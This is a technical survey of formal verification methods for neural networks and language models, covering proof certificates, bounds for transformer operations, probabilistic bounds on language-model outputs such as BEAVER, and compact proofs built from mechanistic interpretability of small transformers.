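Merging neurons could make certificates smaller, but a proof about the smaller network doesn't by itself cover the original. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes a two-part certificate. One part proves that the smaller network meets the specification, and the other proves that the smaller network includes every behaviour of the original.

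If a neuron's value always lies between 0.9 and 1, and its weight to a neuron in the next layer is 2, CORA's merging method can delete the first neuron and add the interval [1.8, 2] to the second neuron's bias. A checker then needs to confirm only the interval bounds and this substitution.

Requiring a certificate of this kind would have exposed the problem with merging neurons in the first hidden layer when inputs can be negative, because the second part would have had no valid proof. Elboher and colleagues present the scheme as work in progress and leave its evaluation to future work, so the reductions in size and time are expected but not yet demonstrated.

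### Checking abstract transformers by machine

A certificate covers a single answer, but researchers can also check the verifier's rules once for all networks. They normally prove by hand that each abstract transformer is sound.

*Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) automates the proof with a tool called ProveSound. The designer writes the transformers in a small language called ConstraintFlow, where DeepPoly's rules for affine layers and ReLUs take about 20 lines. ProveSound then builds a symbolic fragment of a network, with variables in place of particular weights and bounds, and uses the solver Z3 to check whether any values could violate the soundness condition.

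The ReLU rule of DeepPoly took about 1.5 seconds to check, and its affine rule about 15 minutes for layers of up to 2,048 neurons. The result holds for any number of layers but only up to the chosen width. When the researchers inserted random errors into the rules, ProveSound took between a fraction of a second and half an hour to find them. It does not yet handle multi-neuron relaxations, or smooth functions such as the sigmoid, for which soundness may be undecidable.

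ProveSound checks the mathematical rules, not the code of existing libraries, so it would not have examined the faulty pooling code in auto_LiRPA. A compiler can turn ConstraintFlow rules into a working verifier, but users then have to trust the compiler. The proofs also assume real-number arithmetic.

*Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (Gu, Singh and Singh, 2025) uses language models to write the rules. One model proposes several candidates in ConstraintFlow, a second repairs syntax errors, and ProveSound checks whether the results are sound. If none are, the system sends the candidate that comes closest to soundness on sampled inputs back to the first model with counterexamples. For rules that ProveSound can check, soundness does not depend on the model, because the system rejects every candidate that fails.

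This produced a DeepPoly rule for HardSigmoid, a piecewise linear function that had none in the earlier literature, according to Gu and colleagues. GPT-5 found one without counterexamples, while Claude Opus 4 and Llama 4 Maverick needed more rounds of correction. The new rules were as precise as handwritten ones where those existed. A sound rule can still be loose. On one network with the ELU activation function, the new rule proved robustness for only 14% of the correctly classified images.

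Z3 cannot handle ELU, the sigmoid or GELU, an activation function common in language models, so Gu and colleagues checked the rules for these functions by hand. Their description of the GELU rule wrongly assumes that GELU is monotonic and takes the interval bounds from the function's values at the two ends of the input range. For inputs from −2 to 1, those values are about −0.05 and 0.84, but the function is about −0.17 at −0.75, so a verifier that used those bounds would be unsound.

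## Bounding transformers

Nearly all current language models and many image classifiers are transformers. Most of a transformer's arithmetic is linear, and zonotopes and linear bounds handle linear operations exactly. But a transformer also multiplies uncertain quantities by each other, turns scores into weights with the softmax function, and divides each vector by a measure of its own spread. Each of these operations needs its own relaxation, and the network repeats them in every layer.

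### Inside a transformer layer

A transformer represents each token of a text, or each patch of an image, as a vector. Each layer first updates these vectors by attention, which passes information between positions, and then applies a small feed-forward network to each position separately.

In attention, linear maps turn the vector at position i into a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The layer then computes

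score: sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d,

weight: wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢₙ)),

output: wᵢ₁v₁ + … + wᵢₙvₙ,

where d is the number of coordinates in a key. The formula for the weights is the softmax. It makes them positive and makes them add up to 1, so the output is a weighted average of the values. A layer has several heads, which each do this calculation with their own linear maps. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters, has 12 layers of 12 heads each, with d = 64.

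### Products of two uncertain numbers

A ReLU has one input, so a verifier can enclose it between two straight lines. A product xy has two inputs, and its graph is a saddle-shaped surface. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, presented the first verifier for transformers and enclosed this surface between two planes. If x lies between a and A, and y between b and B, then x − a and y − b are never negative. Their product is therefore never negative either, and rearranging (x − a)(y − b) ≥ 0 gives

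xy ≥ bx + ay − ab.

The upper plane follows from (x − a)(B − y) ≥ 0 in the same way. The average gap over the box between the product and either plane is half the width of x's range times half the width of y's. Doubling both widths quadruples this gap, whereas the gap of a ReLU only doubles. Each score is a sum of d such products, so it can accumulate d gaps.

The planes can be very loose when x and y depend on the same input, as they do when a token attends to itself. For example, t · t with t in [−1, 1] has a true range of [0, 1]. The lower plane gives t² ≥ −2t − 1, and this bound falls to −3 at t = 1. Interval arithmetic gives a tighter lower bound of −1.

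### Weights that add up to more than 1

Suppose a head attends to three tokens, and the verifier has bounded each score between 0 and 0.693, so each exponential lies between 1 and 2. A weight is smallest when its own exponential is 1 and the others are 2, and largest in the opposite case, so it lies between 1/5 and 2/4. The three weights must sum to 1, but the three separate intervals of [0.2, 0.5] allow them all to be 0.5 at once, for a total of 1.5. If every token had the value 10, the output would always be 10, but the intervals would allow anything from 6 to 15.

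Now let the values be 4, 2 and 0. The separate intervals allow an output of 0.5 · 4 + 0.5 · 2 = 3. If the verifier also requires the weights to add up to 1, the highest output is 2.6, from the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. No scores produce these weights, because the first weight is 0.5 only if the other two exponentials are both 1, which makes the other weights 0.25 each. The true maximum is 2.5, from the weights 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

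| What the verifier uses | Range of the output |
|---|---|
| Separate intervals for the weights | [1.2, 3.0] |
| The same intervals, with a sum of 1 | [1.4, 2.6] |
| Exact softmax over the score intervals | [1.5, 2.5] |

### Division and residual connections

Layer normalization subtracts from each vector the average of its coordinates and divides the result by their standard deviation. (This leaves out a tiny constant added before dividing and a rescaling afterwards.) In a vector with two coordinates, subtracting the average turns the larger coordinate into half the difference between the two. The standard deviation is also half the difference, so the larger coordinate always becomes 1 after division. But suppose the verifier has only the bounds [3, 5] and [0, 2] for the coordinates. Half their difference then lies in [0.5, 2.5], and dividing this interval by itself gives [0.2, 5]. The bound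 is loose because interval division treats the numerator and denominator as independent, as interval subtraction does with x − x.

Shi and colleagues removed the division from the networks they verified. This made the bounds tighter and left accuracy about the same, but the proofs don't cover models such as GPT-2, which keep the division.

Residual connections add the output of each attention step or feed-forward network to its input, giving x + F(x). Intervals lose precision when F(x) partly cancels x, but linear bounds avoid this because they keep track of how F(x) depends on x. But any error from relaxing F stays in the sum, and the residual connections carry it into every later layer. It widens the ranges of the queries and keys in those layers, and the error from relaxing their products grows faster than the ranges do.

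### The first verifiers

Shi and colleagues broke the softmax into exponentials, a sum, a reciprocal and a product, and bounded each part with linear functions. They tested classifiers with one to three layers that label reviews as positive or negative. They let the vector of one word move anywhere within a ball and searched for the largest radius at which the verifier could prove that the label stays the same.

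They also tried every word in the vocabulary as a replacement and recorded the distance to the closest one that changed the label, which is an upper bound on the true radius. The table gives averages for ten Yelp reviews, using Euclidean distance.

| Layers | Radius proved with intervals | Radius proved with linear bounds | Closest word that changes the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
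| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

With linear bounds, the proved radius is 85% smaller for three-layer transformers than for one-layer ones, while the distance to the closest harmful word is almost the same. The smaller radius is therefore probably due to looser bounds rather than more fragile networks. Shi and colleagues left out large pretrained models such as BERT because existing methods could not bound them tightly.

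Back-substitution through attention is slow because every output position depends on every input position. Shi and colleagues therefore carried bounds forward through the attention steps and used back-substitution only for the rest. On smaller networks, this took about 25 seconds instead of 140 to 180, and the radii were almost the same.

Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) instead used zonotopes in DeepT, the verifier they presented in *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers*. DeepT extends zonotopes to input sets such as Euclidean balls. According to *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022), it gains precision from a constraint on the sum of the softmax weights, like the one that lowered the bound from 3.0 to 2.6 above. It gains speed by reducing the number of noise symbols. For example, a verifier can replace 0.1ε₁ + 0.05ε₂ with 0.15ε₃, which is sound but loses any connection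 to other neurons that use ε₁ or ε₂.

Bonaert and colleagues reported average radii 28 times as large as those of the best earlier method. They also verified long sentences in which every word could be replaced by any of its synonyms. Checking all the combinations one by one would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* that DeepT is faster than the back-substitution method of Shi and colleagues but proves no more. The 28-fold gain was presumably over a quicker and looser version of that method.

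### Mixing two planes

A product has a second lower plane, which follows from (A − x)(B − y) ≥ 0. For t · t, this plane is 2t − 1, which also falls to −3, but at t = −1. The average of the two planes is −1 for every t, which is a much better lower bound here than either plane alone. Any weighted average of the planes is sound because both lie below the product.

Two groups built verifiers on this idea in 2026. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, express the choice between planes as a ReLU. If U₁ and U₂ are the two upper planes, then

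min(U₁, U₂) = U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂).

Replacing this ReLU with a linear lower bound of slope α gives (1 − α)U₁ + αU₂. The verifier can set α by the area rule used for ordinary ReLUs, or adjust it by gradient descent, much as α-CROWN adjusts its slopes.

Their tool, BuFFeT, verified review classifiers with one to six layers and TinyBERT, a compact pretrained model with four layers. As in the 2020 tests, one word's vector could vary, and the networks normalized without division. With optimized slopes, BuFFeT proved radii up to 3.6 times as large as the older method's on six-layer networks and up to about 2.7 times as large on TinyBERT. On one-layer networks, the two methods performed about equally. The average time on six-layer networks for film reviews rose from 11 seconds to 974.

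Huang and colleagues explain why a fixed choice of plane works badly. All mixtures of the two planes have the same average gap, so the average can't be used to choose between them. The gap that matters is the one at the input where the network comes closest to changing its answer, and that input differs from query to query. Huang and colleagues therefore optimize the mixture for each query, and also try planes that touch a curved bound on the product. They report that their approach verified 85% of the instances that existing methods could not.

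### Solving the softmax step exactly

Other researchers focused on the softmax. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) derived tighter curved bounds, along with linear versions, and tested them on small classifiers of digits and film reviews. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, showed that no relaxation is needed if the verifier has an interval for each score and a fixed value for each token.

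If all but one of the exponentials are fixed, the output has the form (cy + P)/(y + Q), where y is the remaining exponential. As y grows, this fraction only rises or only falls, so its maximum is at one end of y's range. The same holds for each exponential, which leaves 2ⁿ combinations of endpoints for n tokens. The output is largest when the tokens with the largest values have their highest possible scores and the rest have their lowest. The verifier can therefore sort the tokens by value and check only where to switch from high to low scores, which leaves n + 1 candidates. In the three-token example, the candidates give outputs of 2, 2.5, 2.4 and 2, so the maximum is 2.5.

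The table compares ordinary CROWN with the new method on small attention classifiers for handwritten digits. It shows the share of correctly classified images proved robust when every pixel can change by up to ε.

| Task | ε | CROWN | With exact softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1, 16 patches | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 0 or 1, 49 patches | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| 0 or 1, 16 patches | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
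| All ten digits, 16 patches | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| All ten digits, 16 patches | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The method took 0.03 to 0.07 seconds per query in selected tests. The gains were smaller for networks that also had a residual connection and a feed-forward part. For pictures of clothing with ε = 0.02, taking the better of the two bounds raised certified accuracy from 5.6% to 14.0%.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that no method can get a better bound from the score intervals alone. A better bound has to use information that the intervals leave out, such as the fact that one change to a query affects all of its scores at once.

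### The source of the hardness

Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proves that the products make attention hard to verify and the softmax does not. Suppose the query is fixed and each of the other tokens can vary independently. The output of a head can then reach a level T exactly when

exp(s₁)(v₁ − T) + … + exp(sₙ)(vₙ − T) ≥ 0

for some allowed inputs, where each v is now a single number, the part of the value that matters for the specification. Each term depends on only one token, so the verifier can maximize the terms separately and then search for the highest T that works. With the values 4, 2 and 0 and T = 2.5, the largest terms are 2 · 1.5 = 3, 1 · (−0.5) and 1 · (−2.5). They add up to 0, which confirms that 2.5 is the maximum.

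The query appears in every score, so if it varies too, the terms no longer separate. Ataei proves that when each token varies within a box, finding the maximum is then NP-hard even with two tokens. Once the scores can move by a constant amount, even approximating the maximum is hard.

Ataei's relaxation tracks products in a matrix, as semidefinite relaxations do. It represents the lower side of the exponential exactly and bounds the upper side with a straight line. Its error shrinks with the square of the perturbation radius, so halving a small radius cuts the error to about a quarter but only halves the output's actual range. With intervals, the error stays a roughly constant fraction of that range, however small the radius.

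Ataei tested the method on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Its bounds were tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN on every head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. But each test covered a single head and changed only its normalized input vectors, so the results don't include the error that would build up across the model's 12 layers.

### From small classifiers to language models

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies zonotopes to all of GPT-2 to certify that its next-token choice stays the same when the token vectors change slightly. The method uses the network's derivatives to approximate it and multiplies the error terms by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of cases at a radius of 0.002, but testing revealed some false certificates. With a factor of 2, there were none in the 450 cases tested, some of which were for a smaller model, but the certified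 share fell to 40%. Passing these tests doesn't make the method sound, since another input might need a larger factor.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also verifies language models with zonotopes, using CORA. It replaces each elementwise nonlinear function with a linear approximation and adds an interval that bounds the error over the whole input set. The enclosure is therefore sound without a safety factor chosen by testing.

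| Work | Network | What can change | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 1 to 3 layers | One word's vector | Average radius of 0.483 for one layer, 0.072 for three | About 25 s on smaller versions |
| Liu, Zhang and Zhao | 1 to 6 layers, TinyBERT | One word's vector | Radius up to 3.6 times the older method's | 3 to 974 s |
| Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi | Small digit classifiers | Every pixel | 1.2% to 92.5% certified at ε = 0.03 | Under 0.1 s in selected tests |
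| Ataei | Single heads of GPT-2 | Vectors the head reads | Typically 4 to 20 times as tight as CROWN | – |
| *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* | GPT-2, 12 layers | Token vectors, radius 0.002 | 40% certified, with an empirical safety factor | – |

The 2026 verification competition that Ladner and colleagues describe also has a transformer benchmark, vit_2023, made up of shallow vision transformers much closer in size to the small classifiers in the table than to GPT-2. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, entered every benchmark and can split cases on nonlinear operations other than ReLUs. Splitting also works for products. If the verifier splits t · t at t = 0, then (x − a)(y − b) ≥ 0 with a = b = 0 gives the exact lower bound t² ≥ 0 on the right half, and the other lower plane gives the same exact bound on the left.

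GPT-2 is small by current standards, since deployed language models usually have billions of parameters. These models also read far longer inputs than the review classifiers, whose test sentences had at most 32 words in the experiments where one word could change.

### Looseness and computing time

The number of products grows with the square of the context length, because each token attends to all the tokens before it. For a text of 1,000 tokens, computing the attention scores in GPT-2 small involves about 4.6 billion products, and multiplying the attention weights by the values involves about 4.6 billion more. In a feed-forward network, the weights are fixed, so the verifier doesn't need to relax any products.

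Deeper models also take more computation. In the method of Shi and colleagues, the number of matrices to compute grows with the square of the number of layers and in proportion to the length of the text. It would grow with the square of both if the method used back-substitution through attention. For zonotopes, the amount of computation also depends on how much of the input can change. GPT-2 small has 768 coordinates per token, so one uncertain token starts with 768 noise symbols and 1,000 uncertain tokens start with 768,000. Each relaxed operation can then add more symbols.

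The first obstacle for fast methods is that their bounds are loose. The older linear bounds take only about 11 seconds on a six-layer network, but at three layers the proved radius is already only about 7% of the distance to the closest harmful word. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), which studies classifiers that screen the inputs and outputs of language models, likewise concludes that errors build up across attention layers until the bounds are too loose to be useful.

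Longer inputs can loosen the bounds less than extra layers do. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested random attention problems with 4 to 128 tokens. As the inputs grew, the share of problems certified fell from 18% to zero, mostly because the problems' average margin under attack fell from about 0.25 to 0.01. The average gap between the proved bound and the best attack grew only from 0.46 to 0.54, and the running time stayed below 0.15 seconds.

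Computing time is the obstacle to tightening the bounds. BuFFeT, which optimizes the planes, took 34 to 97 times as long as the older method. Splitting into cases took 268 to 395 seconds per query on selected small attention networks, while CROWN alone took 0.1 to 0.2 seconds.

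## Bounding the probability of a language model's outputs

Enclosures of a transformer's activations become too loose or too slow to compute at sizes far below those of the language models people use. A verifier can avoid this problem by running the network exactly on one fixed prompt and simplifying the set of possible responses instead. At each step, a language model gives every token a probability of coming next, and the software usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce many responses, and a specification can require, for example, that the acceptable ones have a total probability of at least 0.9.

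### A tree of possible responses

The possible responses to a prompt form a tree. The root is the empty response, each branch adds a token, and a response is complete when the model produces an end token. The probability of reaching a point in the tree is the product of the token probabilities on the path to it. The tree is far too large for a verifier to explore completely.

Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, explore the likeliest part and bracket the rest. Their method needs a test, or oracle, that accepts or rejects any complete response. It stores the explored part of the tree in a token trie, in which responses with the same beginning share a path. The leaves of the trie form the frontier. The method works as follows:

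1. Start with the root as the only leaf. It is unresolved and has probability 1.
2. Pick the unresolved leaf with the highest probability.
3. If that leaf is an incomplete response, run the model once to get the next-token probabilities, and add a new leaf for each token. If it is complete, apply the test.
4. Repeat until no unresolved leaf has a probability above a chosen tolerance ε, or until the budget of model runs is used up.

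Two sums bound the probability that the model's response passes the test:

lower bound = total probability of the leaves that passed,

upper bound = lower bound + total probability of the unresolved leaves.

Suppose a complete response with probability 0.6 passes the test, another with probability 0.1 fails, and an open branch has probability 0.3. The probability of passing is then in the interval [0.6, 0.9]. If the verifier expands the open branch, it might find a complete response with probability 0.2 and further branches with a total probability of 0.1. Expanding the branch doesn't change the interval by itself, because the two parts still add up to 0.3, but if the new response fails the test, the interval shrinks to [0.6, 0.7].

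The interval is sound because every possible response is either a complete leaf or a continuation of exactly one incomplete leaf. If generation always ends, which a length limit ensures, the continuations of an incomplete leaf have the same total probability as the leaf. The lower bound is the probability of passing if all these continuations fail, and the upper bound is the probability if they all pass, so the true probability lies between them. This holds after every step, so a user can stop at any time.

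### Choosing and cutting branches

Expanding the most probable leaf first reaches any given tolerance ε with the fewest model runs. A partial response is never more probable than its own beginning, so if a verifier leaves a partial response with probability above ε unexpanded, some open leaf also has probability above ε. To reach the tolerance, every verifier must therefore expand all partial responses with probability above ε, and this order expands no others.

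The tolerance applies to each leaf separately, so the interval can stay much wider than ε. Suresh and colleagues give a toy example in which a model writes shell commands and the test rejects any that delete files, change permissions or read the password file. With ε = 0.08, the verifier stops after eight model runs with the interval [0.58, 0.91]. Each remaining leaf has a probability of at most 0.06, but these probabilities add up to 0.33.

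The verifier can reject a whole branch at once if no continuation can pass, as when a response already contains the delete command "rm". In the toy example, this saves three model runs and lowers the upper bound to 0.83. For other tests, the verifier has to wait for the complete response. For example, "2024" is not a full date, but the text that follows may complete it.

To save time, BEAVER also discards unlikely tokens and keeps at most 10,000 open leaves. It adds the discarded probability to the upper bound, which keeps the interval sound for the full model. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) instead verifies a truncated model that can choose only among the few most likely tokens at each step. If those tokens hold 99% of the probability at every step, the truncated model covers only about 72% of the original distribution after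 32 steps, and the verdict does not account for the rest.

### How many prompts it settled

Suresh and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks, using 300 prompts for each. The privacy test rejects a response that contains any of 3,294 email addresses from the archives of the energy company Enron. The code test checks for known insecure patterns in C and C++, and the toxicity test uses the Detoxify classifier. Each prompt combines a request with instructions that push the model to misbehave, so the results don't measure behavior in ordinary use.

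A prompt counts as risky if the upper bound is below 0.9, which proves that the model fails the test more than 10% of the time. It counts as safe if the lower bound is above 0.9. Otherwise, it is left open. The table combines the results for all five models, for a total of 1,500 verdicts per task. The last column is for the smallest model, Qwen3-4B.

| Task | Longest response | Risky | Safe | Open | Average interval width |
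|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 16 tokens | 768 | 641 | 91 | 0.004 |
| Insecure code | 32 tokens | 592 | 214 | 694 | 0.248 |
| Toxicity | 32 tokens | 969 | 218 | 313 | 0.224 |

Two of the five models, both from the Qwen3 family, account for 216 of the 218 safe verdicts on toxicity. Loose bounds only partly explain the low number, because some models' responses often failed the toxicity test. Gemma-3-12B's responses passed it with an average probability of between 3% and 32%.

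The researchers compared BEAVER with a sound sampling method given the same budget. The sampling method draws complete responses at random and adds the probability of each distinct response to the total for passes or failures. BEAVER certified risk for 7.6 times as many prompts on toxicity and 1.2 times as many on code. On privacy, the two methods reached nearly the same verdicts, but sampling needed about 13 times as many model runs.

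The factor of 7.6 overstates the advantage over ordinary testing. The budget of 2,500 model runs is enough to generate at least 78 responses of up to 32 tokens. If two thirds of them were toxic, a standard confidence interval would show that the risk exceeds 10%, with a tiny chance of error. The sound sampling method can't show this, because each response adds only its own small probability to the lower bound.

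### Why longer responses are harder

A response in which every token has a probability of 0.9 has a total probability of 0.19 after 16 tokens, 0.03 after 32 and less than one in a billion after 200. As responses get longer, the probability spreads over more of them, until nearly all of it lies in leaves too small to expand. The privacy results benefited from this, and also from the task, since the model has few choices when writing an email address.

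Safety is usually harder to certify than risk. To prove that a prompt is risky, the verifier has to find failures with a total probability above 0.1, and it can often cut off a whole failing branch early. To prove that a prompt is safe, it has to follow responses with a total probability of about 0.9 to the end. Refusals are hard to certify because a model can phrase them in many ways, each with a low probability. In a separate test of reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking decided to refuse a toxic request in 301 chains, but BEAVER certified the answer that followed as safe for only one of them.

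The results improve slowly with more computation. For Qwen3-4B on the code task, lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised the number of safe prompts from 24 to 93 out of 300 and narrowed the average interval from 0.39 to 0.15, but the average number of model runs per prompt rose from 219 to 6,126.

Choosing tokens less randomly helps more. The main results use the model's raw probabilities. With common settings that favour likely tokens and exclude all but the top 20, the same model had 9 open code prompts instead of 144, and 189 safe ones instead of 53. A proof for one setting doesn't cover another, so developers need to verify the setting they deploy. They also need to choose the length limit carefully, because BEAVER treats a response that reaches the limit as complete, and the proof therefore doesn't cover an insecure line that begins at token 33.

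### What the test accepts

The interval bounds the probability that the test accepts a response, which may differ from the probability that the response is acceptable. Detoxify is a neural network that scores each text, and it makes mistakes. The researchers chose a score of 0.5 as the cutoff for "toxic". In an earlier experiment with 318 prompts, raising the cutoff from 0.4 to 0.8 lowered the number of risky prompts for Llama-3.1-8B from 243 to 201. Each count is accurate for its cutoff but does not correct for the classifier's errors. Whether any such test can capture harm or deception is a separate problem.

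### Bounding harm from below

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) searches the same kind of tree but adds up the probabilities of only the harmful responses it finds. The total is a sound lower bound on the probability of harm for one prompt under the chosen sampling settings. The paper assumes that a response with a harmful beginning is harmful whatever follows.

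The search favours branches that are likely to turn harmful. It compares the model's average internal activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless sample responses to find a direction associated with harm, then first explores partial responses whose activations point that way. This affects only the order of the search. If the direction is misleading, the search finds less harm and the bound is lower, but still true.

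In one experiment, the researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive and counted a response as harmful if it named any of three acids. Ordinary sampling with a budget of 1,000 tokens found no harmful responses and gave a 95% confidence interval from 0 to about 0.05 for their probability. With the same budget, the search proved that this probability is at least 4 × 10⁻⁷, or about one response in 2.5 million. The keyword test would also count a refusal that named one of the acids.

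The bound shows that the harmful output is possible, but its true probability could be anything from 4 × 10⁻⁷ to 1, so the method can never certify a prompt as safe. Suresh and colleagues reimplemented the method and compared it with BEAVER on 50 toxicity prompts for Gemma-3-12B. With a similar budget, their reimplementation certified 20 prompts as risky, while BEAVER certified 47.

### Replacing the model with an automaton

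A tree search has to stop at some string length. A weighted automaton might avoid this, because it describes strings of every length with a finite number of states. Each move between states has a weight. The value of a path is the product of its weights, and the value of a string is the sum of the values of all paths that spell it. Established algorithms can answer some questions about all of the automaton's strings at once.

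Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, propose converting a single attention layer into a weighted automaton in two steps. They first rewrite the layer as a recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and updates running sums. This step is exact for a fixed query. They then tabulate the network's output on every string made by joining two strings of up to θ tokens each, and compress the table into an automaton with a chosen number of states.

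If the compression changes the table by at most η, the automaton's output on any string of up to θ tokens is within C·η of the network's, where C depends on θ, the vocabulary and the number of states. The error can go in either direction, so the automaton may give a forbidden response a lower probability than the network does, which means it is not an over-approximation. A sound proof would have to add C·η to the automaton's output for every string of up to θ tokens, and separately bound the probability of longer strings.

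Agarwal and colleagues also propose a statistical test that compares samples from a model with a given automaton. If the differences between the model's and the automaton's probabilities, summed over all strings, total less than ε, then the probabilities they assign to any set of responses differ by less than ε/2. For example, if ε is 0.1 and the automaton never produces a forbidden response, the model produces forbidden responses less than 5% of the time. The test supports this conclusion only at the chosen confidence level. The published proof establishes a weaker test than claimed, because the procedure it relies on distinguishes total differences below ε/3 from those above ε but guarantees nothing in between.

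The table grows exponentially with θ. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and θ = 2, it would have 2.5 billion rows and as many columns. The researchers have not yet tried the method on a real transformer.

### From one prompt to many

Each BEAVER interval covers one exact prompt, so changing a single word requires a new run. To reach a wider conclusion, Suresh and colleagues drew their 300 prompts per task at random from a larger collection. On the code task, 155 of the 300 were risky for Llama-3.3-70B, so with 95% confidence at least 45.9% of the whole collection is risky for that model. This lower limit is valid because open prompts count as not risky.

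That collection has only 4,096 prompts, from 32 requests each paired with 128 sets of instructions. At the reported average of 4.7 seconds per prompt, the verifier could check all of them in under six hours, and no statistics would be necessary. It could not check everything that users might type.

Bounding output probabilities is possible for some specialised models. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, compute similar two-sided intervals for a small model that plans how to manufacture a part. The model has four layers and a vocabulary of 53 tokens. Six features describe each part, which allows only 7,840 different inputs. For the version trained on the most data, they proved that each of the 1,176 parts in the test set has at least a 90% chance of getting a plan with its steps in the right order.

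Reasoning models require sampling even for a single prompt, because their chains of reasoning are too long to enumerate. Suresh and colleagues therefore sampled 50 chains per prompt and computed probability bounds for the answer that follows each one. On the code task, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking drafted code that passed the test in 164 chains, but BEAVER certified the final answer as risky for 80 of them. In the cases the researchers inspected, the draft had stopped just before the insecure line.

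Rounding affects these intervals too. When the researchers repeated a run with the same settings, three to six of the 300 verdicts changed because the software computed slightly different token probabilities. An interval is therefore sound for the probabilities computed in that run, and it must be some margin away from the 0.9 threshold before the verdict applies to the deployed model.

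## Proofs built from explanations of a network's internals

The methods described so far bound a network's arithmetic without using knowledge of what the network has learned to do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to supply that knowledge by studying a trained network's weights and activations to work out, in terms a person can follow, which algorithm the network carries out. Such an explanation is much simpler than the network, so it can serve as an abstraction if a proof bounds everything the explanation leaves out.

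### Turning an explanation into a bound

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, describe how to do this for a classifier:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each input, find a lower bound on the idealised network's margin, which is the score of the right answer minus the highest other score.
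3. For each input, find an upper bound on how much the real network can reduce that margin.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than the possible reduction.

This is the same margin argument used to extend a proof from a full-precision network to its quantized version. The share of inputs counted in step 4 is a lower bound on the network's accuracy.

The bound must hold whatever explanation the verifier receives. A wrong explanation gives an idealised network that differs a lot from the real one, so the bound is low but still valid.

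When there are finitely many inputs, running the network on each of them gives its exact accuracy without any explanation. An explanation is therefore useful only if it leads to a compact proof, which takes less time to check than running the network on every input. The checking time doesn't include the time researchers spend studying the network.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on Max-of-K, a task in which a transformer reads K whole numbers and outputs the largest. They trained 151 transformers from different random starting points, with K = 4 and numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has one layer with a single attention head, no feed-forward part and 8,320 parameters. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

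All 151 networks learned much the same method. The attention head gives each number an attention score that rises by about 1.24 when the number rises by 1, so a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. The head then copies whatever it attends to. If the other three numbers are each one below the largest, the largest gets about 53% of the attention. If each is five below, it gets 99.4%.

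This explanation is only approximately true. For example, copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, though only one sequence in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers. A number's position in the sequence also slightly affects the scores.

The brute-force proof runs a transformer on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) sequences of four numbers. This takes about a minute, lead author Jason Gross said in an interview (Filan, 2025, episode 40 of the podcast AXRP). There would be about 10³⁶ sequences of twenty numbers.

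A much shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. In the sequence 5, 9, 40, 12, for example, 40 is the largest number, and the network reads its answer from the position of the last number, 12. If the network is right on all the simpler sequences that combine 40 and 12 with only 5s or only 9s, it is also right on the mixed one. The verifier therefore needs to check only combinations of three numbers, fewer than a million in all, and it assumes the worst order for each.

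This "cubic" proof takes about 34 million arithmetic operations, compared with 140 trillion for brute force, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.31%. Lengthening the sequence from four numbers to twenty would multiply the number of operations by about 25 for the cubic proof and by more than 10²⁸ for brute force, although the proof's guarantee might be weaker for longer sequences.

### Shorter proofs and weaker guarantees

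Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 variants shorter than the cubic proof. The table shows some of them, with averages over the 151 transformers. "Unexplained dimensions" is an estimate of how many free parameters the explanation doesn't determine and the proof therefore has to check.

| Proof | Operations | Unexplained dimensions | Guaranteed accuracy |
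|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without separating averages | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, simplified direct path | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 63.3% |
| The same, with a cruder error bound | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 0.0003% |

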